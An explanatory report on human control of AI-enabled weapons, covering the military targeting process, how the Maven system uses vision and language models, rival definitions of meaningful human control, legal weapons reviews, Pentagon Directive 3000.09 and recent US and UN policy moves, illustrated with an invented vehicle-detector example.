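# Human control of AI-enabled weapons and the worth of company pledges on military use

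## How AI enters a decision to attack

An AI-enabled weapon system is a weapon, or the chain of sensors and software serving it, in which artificial intelligence helps to find, choose or strike targets. A few such systems attack on their own once a person has switched them on. Many more sort through imagery and other intelligence and show a person possible targets. Governments have argued for over a decade about whether systems that attack on their own need a binding treaty. Some companies that supply military AI have promised to keep it out of certain uses, for instance by restricting it to "non-offensive" work. Whether people really control an attack, and whether the supplier's promise limits how the system is used, both depend heavily on where in the attack process the AI is used.

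Suppose a company sells an army a model that detects military vehicles in aerial images. The model finds 95% of the military vehicles in view and wrongly flags 2% of the civilian ones. The army uses it over an area that holds 10 military and 500 civilian vehicles. An officer looking at a flagged vehicle mostly wants to know how likely it is to be military. The officer can't tell this from either percentage alone, because it also depends on how many civilian vehicles are in the area.

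### The six steps of the targeting process

Armed forces treat an attack as the outcome of a process that can be set out in six steps: find, identify, nominate, approve, engage and assess. In its joint targeting manual, the US Department of Defense (2018) divides the process into find, fix, track, target, engage and assess, with identification under "fix" and both nomination and approval under "target". The manual has changed since then, and the US Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Quarterly Newsletter* (2026) mentions 50 revised definitions that the Air Force has adopted from it. Planners may work through the steps over days for a target they already know about, or within minutes for one that has just appeared.

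In the find step, sensors pick up something that may deserve attention. Staff then pursue it, pass it to slower planning, keep looking or discard it. AI is attractive here mainly because there is so much material to review. An executive of the satellite company Maxar said in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its imagery, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS. A detection model can go through all of it and mark what looks relevant. The invented vehicle detector works at this step. If it misses a vehicle and no other sensor picks that vehicle up, nobody later in the process will consider it.

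To identify the object, staff turn sensors on it, confirm what and where it is, and estimate how long they will be able to attack it. Software can compare its shape or signals with the profile of a known category, or check one source against another. In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the international lawyer Aurel Sari (2026) cites reports that Israel's Habsora system checks whether a flagged telephone is at a particular address before it raises an alert. Such checks are most useful when the sources are independent. If the army in the example "confirms" a vehicle by running the same model over the same image again, it learns almost nothing. Staff also have to keep the target in view, and if they lose it, they generally have to locate and identify it again.

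Nomination begins with a review of whether the target fits the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement, and whether any restriction protects it. Staff then match weapons to the target, work out options and recommend one. AI can rank the targets and compare the available aircraft or missiles. Sari thinks quality control of intelligence is harder to automate because judging a source's credibility is hard to reduce to formal rules, though software already helps by looking for corroboration.

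A commander, or someone the commander has authorized, then approves or refuses the attack. By this stage, staff should have estimated the likely harm to civilians. The Department of Defense states in its manual that the decision on an attack that may kill civilians must not rest solely on a mechanical or numerical process or on casualty estimates. Under this rule, software, including AI, can still produce most of what the approving officer looks at, including the image, its label, the harm estimate and the written summary.

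In the engage step, the order goes to the unit that will carry it out, and checks on the target's identity continue until the strike. AI may steer the munition, and in some weapons it also picks the object to hit. Afterwards, staff assess whether the weapon hit and what damage it did, and software can help by comparing images from before and after. Mistakes in this assessment also matter, because commanders may authorise a second attack if the assessment finds that the first missed.

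Sari mainly argues that people and machines select a target by applying a series of political, operational and legal filters to a shrinking pool of candidates, rather than by making a single choice. He finds that AI tools now appear at every stage, but no existing system automates the whole process. If he is right, asking whether a human approved the strike covers one step of six, and the person at that step chooses among the targets left by the earlier filters. The steps can also be combined. The Department of Defense notes that an aircraft carrying both sensors and weapons may complete the first five steps of the department's targeting sequence alone, with much less coordination and approval.

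### Three classes of system

The vehicle detector could serve in three quite different systems without any change to its error rates.

A vehicle detector could be part of a decision-support system, which is software that proposes or ranks targets for a person to approve. In that role, the detector only marks vehicles on an analyst's screen. Sari's test is whether the software produces physical effects. A decision-support system does not, and at least one human decision comes between its output and any use of force.

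The army could instead connect the detector to a missile that fires only when a person approves. The Pentagon calls this a "semi-autonomous" weapon, which it defines as one intended to engage only "individual targets or specific target groups that have been selected by an operator". Because the definition includes groups, an operator may approve an attack on a convoy without having looked at every truck in it.

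Or the army could put the detector inside an autonomous weapon, which, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further action by a person. Such a munition might circle over the area and dive at a vehicle that the model flags. People still decide what category of object the weapon should look for and where to send it. But as A News explains, the operator may not know exactly which target the weapon will strike, or when and where. Autonomous weapons predate the current interest in AI. The US Navy's Phalanx gun, in service since 1980, searches for, tracks and fires at incoming missiles without operator input during the engagement. Many military drones are not autonomous weapons, because a remote pilot makes the decisions.

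A company can therefore sell the same model for all three purposes, and no one can tell from the model alone which one the army intends.

### In, on and out of the loop

People often describe these arrangements by the human's position relative to a "loop" of sensing, deciding and acting. With a human in the loop, the system cannot attack until a person approves. With a human on the loop, the system attacks by itself while a person supervises and can stop it. With the human out of the loop, nobody supervises the attack or can intervene after activation. A weapon with a human on the loop is still an autonomous weapon, because the attack goes ahead if the supervisor does nothing.

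The labels are useful for describing a design, but they are poor evidence of the quality of control, because they show only that a person has a certain power, not whether that person has the knowledge, time or authority to use it well. Suppose that two officers in the example are both in the loop. One studies each flagged vehicle for ten minutes, with fresh video and a colleague to consult, and can refuse without penalty. The other has a few seconds per vehicle and sees only a still image with a box drawn on it. Sari describes the same range in existing systems, some of which inform a decision that remains open, while others may reduce the operator's role to confirmation.

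The labels also don't reliably rank systems by how much control a person has. A crew that activates a defensive gun against incoming missiles, far from any civilians, may decide more about what gets hit than a hurried officer does by pressing "approve". People disagree about how much knowledge, time and power a person needs for control to count as meaningful.

### Image recognition, language models and Maven

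Military users rely on two different kinds of AI in this work. The vehicle detector is a narrow image-recognition model that developers train on pictures suited to one task, and it returns a label and a location. A large language model is a general-purpose system trained on a vast range of text, code and other material. It can answer questions, summarise reports or suggest a plan. This difference affects how people can check the output. Testers can run the vehicle detector on images whose contents they already know and report how often it errs. They have no comparable error rate for a paragraph about what an enemy commander probably intends, and errors in fluent prose may be harder to spot than a box around the wrong truck.

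The Pentagon's Maven Smart System uses both vision models and language models. It is a product of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017. Google left the project in 2018 after protests by its staff, and the data company Palantir is now the main contractor. CSIS reports that the version at US Central Command drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Vision models search live drone and satellite feeds and draw a yellow box around each potential target. In one interface, a user can select a target, compare nearby strike assets by time, distance and fuel, order the strike and watch the result. Language models let users question the system in ordinary words, and commanders can have it generate lists of targets by type, such as radar stations, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Harper (2026), *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*,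 reports that a Pentagon official put the number of users at over 100,000 in September 2026, up from about 50,000 in January, before the war with Iran began.

The roles of the two kinds of model overlap. *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, an October 2026 BBC report republished by MyJoyOnline, cites people familiar with Maven who said that visual data from the system was fed into Claude, Anthropic's language model, and into other language models for tasks that included identifying potential targets. Officials also used the technology to compile one-page briefs for their superiors. (The Pentagon told the BBC that it had since stopped using Anthropic's products.) A general-purpose model can thus affect both which objects are considered as targets and what the approving officer reads about them.

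Palantir says that its software makes no lethal decisions and that people remain responsible for selecting and approving targets, as Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026) reports. This would make Maven a decision-support system, and nothing in the public descriptions of how it works contradicts that. But the classification doesn't show how much thought people give each approval. CSIS believes that Maven can speed up targeting without any loss of rigour or judgment. Its most striking evidence is that, in US Army exercises in 2023 and 2024, a targeting cell of roughly 20 people matched the performance of one that had more than 2,000 staff in the 2003 Iraq war. This is an impressive gain in productivity but weaker evidence about judgment, since the smaller cell also has far fewer people who might notice a mistake.

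### The three legal rules

International humanitarian law, the law governing conduct in war, applies to attacks with all three classes of system. Three of its rules matter most here:

- Distinction: attackers may aim only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian property.
- Proportionality: attackers must not go ahead if they expect harm to civilians that would be excessive in relation to the military advantage they anticipate.
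- Precautions: those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military one, and must take all feasible steps to spare civilians.

As Sari points out, the proportionality rule applies only to an attack on a military objective, so verification has to come first. This order is easy to follow when an officer approves an attack on one particular vehicle, but much harder with an autonomous weapon, because the person who activates it has chosen a category of target and does not yet know which vehicle it will find. On Sari's reading, the International Committee of the Red Cross holds that the operator must complete the verification before launch. Sari argues that this is impossible because the duty concerns the actual object under attack, and so continues until someone or something has identified that object. In the invented army's case, an officer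 who sees each flagged vehicle can at least try to establish whether it is one of the 10 or one of the 500. If the munition selects its own target, the weapon itself has to perform any check on that vehicle after launch.

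## Deciding what counts as meaningful human control

Many governments and campaigners call for "meaningful human control" of weapons, by which they mean that people should have enough knowledge, time and power over an attack to decide on it and be responsible for it. Four influential accounts of how much is enough sometimes lead to opposite conclusions about the same weapon.

Two cases show the differences. In one, the crew of a warship far out at sea switches on an anti-missile gun such as the Phalanx, and a sailor watches it and can switch it off. In the other, the invented army builds its vehicle detector into a loitering munition, which circles until it finds a target. An officer launches it over a town where the 10 military and 500 civilian vehicles are moving. It can search for two hours, and nobody can call it back.

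### Article 36 and the individual attack

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from Article 36, a British campaign group that shares its name with the treaty provision on legal reviews of new weapons. In 2013 the UK government was assuring Parliament that its weapons would always be under human control, but a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note had described letting an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensor data as "only a small technical step" and potentially legal. Article 36 responded in *Killer Robots* by asking the government to commit to meaningful human control over "individual attacks". Planners and operators would need adequate information about the area, the weapon's effects and the reason for proposing a given object as a target. A person would have to take a positive action to start the attack, and the people who assessed and launched it would be accountable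 for the outcome.

The group insisted on individual attacks because the law of war expects people to judge attacks one at a time. A commander who sends out a weapon that searches for targets across a region for a week might call the entire week one attack and judge it once. Article 36 (2016) argues that autonomy could in this way broaden what counts as an attack until the legal judgement means very little. On this view, one attack may include several targets, but a machine must not go from one attack to the next without a person judging each.

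By 2016 the group had expanded its requirements to four:

- technology that is predictable, reliable and transparent to its users
- accurate information about the goal, the technology and the surroundings
- timely human judgement, with the possibility of timely intervention
- accountability, for those who build and maintain the system as well as for the commander

It also argued that, in equally complex environments, a weapon that operates over a larger area or for longer is less predictable, so the person who launched it has less control. Complexity matters too, since a large stretch of sea may be easier to understand than a few streets.

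The gun meets these standards fairly well, though Article 36 stops short of approving it. The group observed in 2013 that the case for such guns depends on the operator understanding the sensors and controlling where and for how long the guns operate. It complained that British doctrine never specified what those limits should be.

The munition does much worse. In *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013), Article 36 describes an existing type of munition that searches a set area for the heat of a combat vehicle's engine, and warns that a tractor, a lorry or a school bus could match. The army's detector could make similar mistakes. With a 2% error rate, it would flag about ten of the 500 civilian vehicles. The munition also searches for two hours, by which time what the officer knew about the streets at launch is badly out of date. Because Article 36 sets no numerical limit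 on area or duration, we can say only that the munition probably fails. In its 2016 paper, Article 36 considers a group of fighting vehicles spread over an increasingly wide area, and concedes that neither existing law nor its own four elements immediately show when the commander knows too little.

### Horowitz and Scharre's informed decision

Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, start from the weapons that armed forces already use. They describe a fighter pilot who fires a missile at an aircraft too far away to see. The pilot may have only seconds to decide and knows the target only through sensors and computers, and a computer steers the missile. They consider this meaningful control because the pilot knows enough to judge whether the shot is lawful. In their view, then, control doesn't require seeing the target or deliberating at length.

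"Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems: A Primer" concludes that meaningful human control has three components. Operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon. They know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure they act lawfully. And the weapon has been tested, and the operators trained, well enough for them to control it effectively.

The gun easily meets the standard for meaningful human control. At least 30 countries had supervised defensive systems of this kind by 2015. Horowitz and Scharre count them as controlled because people set the rules of engagement, decide when to switch the system on and watch it while it runs, even though nobody has to press a button for each missile.

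Their verdict on the munition would depend on what the officer knew at launch, and they wouldn't fail it merely because nobody can recall it. An officer who knows the detector's error rate and the state of the traffic can foresee that the munition may well hit a civilian car, and it is hard to see how that officer could be ensuring that the attack is lawful. The same launch might pass if the officer had reliable information that the civilians had left.

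Taking current practice as the benchmark has a weakness. Horowitz and Scharre say that states are unlikely to adopt a definition that rules out weapons they now use without controversy. This prediction is sensible, but it doesn't show that people control those weapons well. They also mention that in 2003 the US Patriot air-defence system shot down two coalition aircraft by mistake and killed the pilots.

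They also leave open whether a person must exercise control when setting the rules of engagement, when ordering a particular attack or when designing the weapon. This gap is large because the munition could pass if control over the rules of engagement were enough, but fail if someone had to control the particular attack. In a statement to a UN meeting, the Center for a New American Security, the think tank that published the paper, declined to say whether states should adopt meaningful human control as a concept at all (CNAS 2015).

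### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) ask what kind of control makes someone morally responsible. They take their answer from a theory of free will by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On that theory, people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone with a severe fear of open spaces may recognise a good reason to help a person in trouble outside and still be unable to leave the house, because the process behind their behaviour doesn't respond well enough to reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a weapon as part of the process through which people act, and derive two conditions from this.

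The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, and to the facts on which those reasons depend. To spell out "respond", they adapt Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Let P be the statement that children are present at the target. A system tracks P if both of these hold:

- if P were true, the system would indicate that children are present
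- if P were false, the system would not indicate that children are present

The system must therefore give the right answer across a reasonable range of situations that might have arisen, not only in the one that did. When a change in the facts alters what people have reason to do, the system's behavior must change too.

One of their examples is an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies but was actually detecting snow, which appeared in most of the wolf pictures. It would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. Similarly, if most of the military vehicles in the vehicle detector's training and test pictures stood on dirt tracks, it might score 95% by recognising dirt.

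The tracing condition requires that responsibility for what a system does be traceable to at least one person who helped design or use it and who properly understood what it could do. The standard example is a drunk driver, who may be unfit to make decisions at the moment of the crash but is responsible for having chosen to drink. With complex machines, responsibility has to be traced through many people. An airline pilot who relies on a collision-avoidance system, for example, also relies on its engineers and inspectors. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that operators have a duty to check beforehand whether a system will let them do what they ought to do, and designers a duty to make this check possible.

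Their account sets a stricter test for the gun than Horowitz and Scharre's does. They describe a British Goalkeeper gun in the Falklands war that classified an incoming Argentine Exocet as friendly because the missile was a French type. The history may be unreliable, but the point doesn't depend on it. The crew wanted the gun to fire at enemy missiles, but it responded to the missile's type, which allies normally used. A gun could fail the tracking condition like this even with an informed and well-trained crew watching it.

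The munition meets the tracking condition only if its detector responds to everything that would give a conscientious commander reason to hold fire. The detector may fail to distinguish an army ambulance, which the law protects, from other military vehicles. Tracing depends on who understood the weapon. If the supplier told the officer that the model finds 95% of military vehicles but didn't mention its errors in town traffic, responsibility may lead back to the company, or to the officials who bought the model without asking about such errors.

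Neither condition requires an operator to watch the weapon. The relevant reasons may be those of designers, policymakers or legislators, so a munition that responded to all of them could count as controlled with nobody supervising it. A detector that returns only a label and a location is far from responding to all these reasons. People may disagree about whose reasons are relevant, and the two philosophers acknowledge that this is a moral question their definition doesn't settle. They also don't claim that control makes a weapon good, since people can fully control a system and use it for bad ends.

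### The Red Cross's limits

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war, concentrates on the limits that a weapon needs before anyone could properly judge its attacks. It wants a treaty to ban autonomous weapons that target people directly, and those whose effects users can't sufficiently understand, predict or explain. For all other autonomous weapons, the ICRC proposed four kinds of limit in 2021:

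- on targets, for instance to objects that are military by nature
- on duration, area and scale, so that a person can judge and control a specific attack
- on situations, for instance to places where no civilians or civilian objects are present
- on the way people work with the weapon, so that someone supervises it and can intervene or deactivate it in time

The ICRC's wording on civilians has since become stricter. Its *Autonomous weapons*, which sets out the 2021 recommendations, uses "such as" to present keeping the weapons to places without civilians as one example of a limit. The ICRC (2026) now writes "namely", which makes that restriction the rule.

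The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) explains the reasoning behind the limits. The people who activate an autonomous weapon don't choose the specific object it strikes, and nobody intervenes afterwards, so the ICRC holds that they must judge the lawfulness of every possible strike when they activate it. They can do this only if the range of possible outcomes is small. The limit on targets follows from the same reasoning. A warship will almost certainly still be a military target when the weapon strikes, but a civilian lorry that was carrying ammunition at activation may have unloaded it by then and no longer be a military target.

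The gun at sea meets all four limits: incoming missiles are military by nature, no civilians are nearby, each engagement is short and a sailor can stop the gun. The munition would break at least three of them even with a better detector, because it flies among civilians, searches for two hours and can't be stopped.

The accounts differ most if the army has strong evidence that every civilian has left the town. Horowitz and Scharre could then approve the munition, because they leave the decision to a well-informed commander. Article 36 would want to know how long the evidence would remain valid, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would still ask about the ambulance. The ICRC would still object, because the homes and schools left in the town are civilian objects. It also doubts that any commander could foresee enough in such a place.

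States could still dispute the wording of the ICRC's limits. Defense One (2021) quoted Scharre's prediction that, if states took up the proposals, they would start to argue about what makes an autonomous weapon "unpredictable". The ICRC's definition leaves room for that argument because it depends heavily on what counts as understanding a weapon's effects "sufficiently".

### The charge of vagueness

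Horowitz and Scharre warned that, without a clear definition, meaningful human control risks being only a "pleasant-sounding catchphrase". Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, note that even people who favour the requirement haven't agreed on what it requires. It also isn't always clear what people are supposed to control. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, pointed out in 2014 that it could be the weapon system, its critical functions or each attack.

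Article 36 replies that critics have focused on the adjective, and that "appropriate", "effective" or "sufficient" would be just as vague until states said what kind of control they had in mind. "Meaningful" marks a threshold that states still have to define.

This was a good answer in 2016, but it has become less convincing as states have kept talking without defining the term. The Lieber Institute's *Unity in Principle, Variation in Practice* (2026) compares three European governments. Germany treats meaningful human control as a legal requirement that covers both design and use. France would prohibit fully autonomous lethal weapons but accept "partially autonomous" ones if policies across their life cycle ensure sufficient control. Britain uses the phrase "context-appropriate human involvement", which is close to the US phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". A government can support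 any of these wordings without having decided its position on a specific case, such as a munition over a town.

"Meaningful human control" is vague, so there is good reason to distrust the phrase when a ministry's statement or a company's brochure uses it without defining it. The vagueness is a weaker reason to drop the idea, because people have turned it into usable criteria. For example, Cook proposes in *Taming Killer Robots* to assess weapons by time, geography and discernment.

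### The last click

Other critics think the debate focuses too much on the person who approves or aborts a strike. Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* describes control as a series of judgements made throughout a weapon's life. Developers choose the training data, the learning method and what the operator's screen shows. Commanders decide whether to use the weapon, against what, where and for how long. Operators guide it, observe it and end an engagement if something goes wrong. Operators are the final safeguard, but in some ways they have the least control, particularly if they are tired or the machine is too fast for them.

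Much of this objection is right. The decision to switch on the ship's gun matters more than anything the sailor does in the following seconds. But the objection applies mainly to the popular picture of control. Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, already asked for mechanisms before, during and after a weapon's use, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven explicitly include designers in their account of control.

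When control is also spread over many people, everyone in the chain may make a sensible judgement without anyone judging the particular attack. The engineers who picked the detector's training pictures did so long before the launch, and couldn't know that one street in the town would hold a market that day. Article 36 accepts that the information may come from many people and systems, but insists that it must come together at some point where someone can make an informed judgement. Under the Just Security proposal, states would specify who exercises judgement, and where and when, which partly meets the concern. Unless they do, a claim of control "across the life cycle" will be very hard to check.

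By contrast, Holland Michel (2026), in *Outdated language obscures the risks of autonomous weapons*, thinks "meaningful" is too passive as well as too vague, because an armed force can have a chain of command and an off switch that nobody ever uses. He prefers "mindful human control", under which the user is present, conscious and undistracted, and knows when fatigue or bias is distorting a decision. An interface could support this by making the user check other sources for signs of nearby civilians before approving an attack.

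This is a useful correction for systems that wait for approval, where a person can formally hold all the power yet hardly think. It fits the ship's gun less well, because no sailor can deliberate over each incoming missile and, as Holland Michel writes, "it is impossible to rush a mindful act". The crew would have to think carefully before switching the gun on. Holland Michel calls mindfulness measurable but doesn't say how to measure it. He also concedes that it may be too late to replace the established phrase, and suggests that investigators could at least ask after an incident whether the user was attentive and questioned the machine's output.

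### Older weapons

Some proposed standards for new weapons are stricter than any applied to old ones. In 2014 the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group that campaigns on autonomous weapons, said that a commander must have "full contextual and situational awareness" of the target area and a means of rapidly aborting the attack. Horowitz and Scharre reply that armies have lacked perfect knowledge of the target area since at least the invention of the catapult, and that nobody could call back a stone from a sling. Artillery crews often fire at places they can't see and can't recall an ordinary shell.

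The ICRC's 2025 paper answers this best. Users of most older weapons choose a specific target at a specific time and place. A shell may miss, but the crew chose where to aim it. The officer who launches the munition chooses only a kind of vehicle, and the munition's sensors determine which one it strikes, when and where. The extra limits compensate for the choice the officer has given up. Some older weapons have faced such limits too. The ICRC counts landmines as unsophisticated autonomous weapons, and states restricted or banned them because of the harm they did to civilians.

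Horowitz and Scharre are still right that requiring all weapons to be recallable would rule out most projectiles. The need for recall grows the longer a weapon operates after launch. A shell usually lands within a minute or two, so little can change after the crew fires it. Much more can change in a town over two hours, so Article 36 says weapons operating for longer may need some means of timely intervention.

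### A test in five parts

None of these accounts settles every case, but together they provide five questions to ask about a particular attack and the person said to control it.

1. Does the person know what the system will do? This includes what it responds to, how often it errs in surroundings like these, and what else is there for it to hit.
2. Does the person have time to judge? The judgement may come before activation, provided that the facts behind it are still true when the weapon fires.
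3. Can the person refuse the attack or stop it? The longer the weapon operates after launch, the more important it is to be able to stop it.
4. Has the person bounded the targets, the area and the duration? The bounds have to be tight enough for the person to foresee what might happen inside them.
5. Can someone hold the person to account? There must be an identifiable person who made the decision and understood enough to answer for it.

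Horowitz and Scharre would object to requiring recall for every weapon, so for a shell or a short-range missile the power to refuse before firing is enough. The ICRC would want the fourth question to exclude any place with civilians or civilian objects. The test doesn't exclude these places, so it is more lenient than the ICRC's standard.

The answers also depend on one another. The gun's crew can't judge each missile, but their judgement at activation stays valid because what the gun shoots at, and where, is tightly limited. The munition's officer set an area and a time limit, but both limits are too wide for the officer to know what will happen within them. Accountability can't make up for this lack of control. Stop Killer Robots' *Box V* (2026), a campaign statement on the draft text under discussion at the UN, holds that meaningful accountability is possible only where there is meaningful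 control. Investigators can blame an officer who signs for an attack without understanding the weapon, even though that officer never controlled the attack.

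## Finding which rules bind the weapon and its user

The five questions in that test aren't law, so an armed force can do badly on all of them without breaking a rule. No treaty yet covers autonomous weapons as a class. An army that wants to use one has to obey the general law of war, review the weapon first, and follow any policy its government has adopted. These duties fall mainly on states and their forces, so the company that sells the vehicle detector has no treaty duty to review it.

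The general law of war already restricts how the officer can use the munition. Over the town, it is about as likely to hit a civilian vehicle as a military one, so launching it there would almost certainly violate the ban on indiscriminate attacks, which follows from the rule of distinction. But the ban doesn't forbid the munition itself, and the officer could lawfully use it against a column of tanks in an empty desert.

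### What a weapons review asks

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires a state to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon "in some or all circumstances". The duty covers weapons a state buys as well as those it develops. The United States hasn't joined the protocol, but the Pentagon requires legal reviews under its own policy. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) explains that these reviews are meant to ensure that autonomous functions comply with the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions.

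Military or defence-ministry lawyers usually conduct the review, with help from engineers and weapons testers. They ask whether a treaty bans the weapon outright, as one bans blinding lasers. They also ask whether the weapon by its nature causes unnecessary suffering, and whether soldiers can aim it at a specific military target and limit its effects. They answer these questions for the way the army expects to use the weapon. For the munition, they would need to know how often the detector makes mistakes in the places where the army plans to fly it. They might approve it for deserts but not for towns.

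How well the review checks the army depends on the state that runs it. The state that wants the weapon also judges it, the protocol doesn't require it to publish the result, and no international body inspects the work. If the detector runs only on an analyst's screen, the lawyers may never review it, because it is debatable whether software that only recommends targets counts as a "weapon, means or method of warfare".

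### When the model changes after the review

Reviewers examine a weapon as it exists at the time, but suppliers can keep changing its software afterward. Suppose the lawyers approve the munition, and six months later the supplier sends an update that finds 98% of military vehicles instead of 95%, but wrongly flags 4% of civilian ones instead of 2%. The supplier could truthfully advertise better detection, but over the town the new version would flag about 20 civilian vehicles instead of ten. The munition would look the same to the officer launching it. Retraining can also cause errors in conditions that the old version handled well. Lawyers can't find these errors by reading a description of the update, so someone has to test the model again.

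Armed forces can't easily repeat the entire review for every update, so they need a threshold for repeating it. The Pentagon set one for counter-drone weapons in a memorandum described in *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, a Pentagon release republished by the St. Kitts Nevis Observer. The services won't repeat a weapons safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless "a material change creates a new risk". Legal reviews will generally take no more than ten days once the lawyers have the necessary information.

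Ten days may be plenty for lawyers with good test data. Deciding whether a change is material is harder, since people may not know until they have tested the new version. The supplier usually knows most about what changed and has a commercial reason to call it minor.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The best-known national policy is the Pentagon's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), first issued in 2012. It is an internal order, so the Pentagon can change it without a vote in Congress. Its central standard requires developers to design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

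This doesn't require a person to approve each attack. The Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that people can exercise judgment through broader decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, without controlling it manually. The appropriate level also varies. For example, the Lieber Institute says a defensive counter-drone system may need less real-time human input than a loitering munition in a city. Requiring a person to approve every attack would amount to banning autonomous weapons, but the directive sets out how the Pentagon approves them.

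The directive does require developers to show through testing that a weapon works as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must also complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it cannot, it must break off or seek further input from the operator.

Some weapons also need a senior review. The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, together with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, must approve the weapon before formal development begins. It needs approval again before it enters service, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the one for research and engineering. A working group created in 2023 prepares the paperwork. Michael Horowitz, then a Pentagon official, told Breaking Defense that the group doesn't change who makes the decision.

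Four kinds of system are exempt from the senior review, though they still need testing and legal review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
- autonomous weapons that defend crewed bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, if an operator supervises them and they target objects rather than people
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again only against objects
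- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, such as some kinds of electronic jamming

If the invented army were American, the directive wouldn't cover the detector on an analyst's screen, because it applies only to weapon systems. A missile that fired only at targets an operator had selected would be exempt from the senior review, and so would the Phalanx gun on its ship. The loitering munition would need both senior approvals, and a new senior review if an update substantially changed its algorithms, targets or surroundings. The reviewers could still approve it, because the directive doesn't prohibit flying over towns or targeting people. If the military need is urgent, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review but not the legal one.

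The directive therefore mainly governs who must approve a weapon, and does much less to limit which weapons can be approved. Human Rights Watch (2023) accepted that the directive showed the Pentagon was serious about having a process, but called it an inadequate response to the risks. According to Breaking Defense, the 2023 revision lengthened the directive from 15 pages to 24 and added a flowchart, but imposed no major new limits on development.

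Outsiders also struggle to find out how the Pentagon applies Directive 3000.09. A spokesperson quoted in DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) refused to discuss the review of any particular weapon. A supplier's claim that its product "complies with 3000.09" is thus weak evidence of scrutiny, because it could be true whether senior officials examined the weapon twice or never had to examine it.

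### The order to rewrite it

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). It isn't clear whether the Pentagon met the deadline, so anyone relying on the 2023 text would need to check whether a newer version has replaced it.

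Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator, objected to the pace in a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. Gallego (2026) noted that the memorandum aims to remove "unnecessary barriers" to rapid deployment, and warned that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. He also warned that an adversary might trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing such an incident so that the host country would restrict or expel American forces.

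The Pentagon's targeting doctrine suggests which way policy is heading. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a republished Bloomberg report, describes how the Pentagon revised the doctrine in April without announcing it. The revised doctrine describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and raises the possibility that future wars will require completely autonomous systems. It also acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. That may be true of current practice, but Directive 3000.09 doesn't guarantee it.

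### What Congress has passed and proposed

Congress has mostly asked the Pentagon for information. As the Congressional Research Service explains, the defence act for fiscal year 2024 requires the Pentagon to tell the defence committees about changes to the directive within 30 days. The following year's act requires annual reports through 2029 on which lethal autonomous weapons the Pentagon has approved and deployed. AGORA, an online archive of AI laws and bills, summarises a further measure under which the committees would be told of any waiver within 30 days, along with the reason for it and how long it is expected to last. The notice could have a classified annex, so the public might learn very little from it.

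Tokuda's (2026) proposed House amendment to the 2027 defense bill would write a requirement for operating weapon systems into law. The defense secretary could waive the requirement but would have to report to Congress on the scenario, the reason, the monitoring and the steps to limit errors and unintended harm. The amendment will have no effect unless the final act includes it.

Both branches are also working to field these weapons faster. The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 bill would create a robotic and autonomous systems command with its own budget. Hegseth has announced a similar Autonomous Warfare Command. Officials want it to begin operating by October 2027, according to Vincent (2026), *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous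 Warfare Command*. If Congress doesn't pass the legislation they want, they expect the secretary to delegate his existing powers.

None of these US measures would stop the invented army from launching its munition over the town. At most, those already in force would require the Pentagon to tell Congress that it had approved such a weapon.

### The expert group's text on control and judgment

Any international rules will probably start from work under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty whose protocols restrict particular kinds of weapon. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. In 2023 they told a group of governmental experts to draft elements of an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons "without prejudging its nature". The group could therefore agree on what the rules might contain without deciding whether they would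 be legally binding.

The group adopted its report on 4 September 2026. Its chair, Robert in den Bosch, presented the report at a meeting whose automatic transcript appears in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. He said the agreed elements require control and human judgment and specify how people exercise them. They also cover accountability and ways to reduce risk, and require that people can understand a weapon's use and expected effects.

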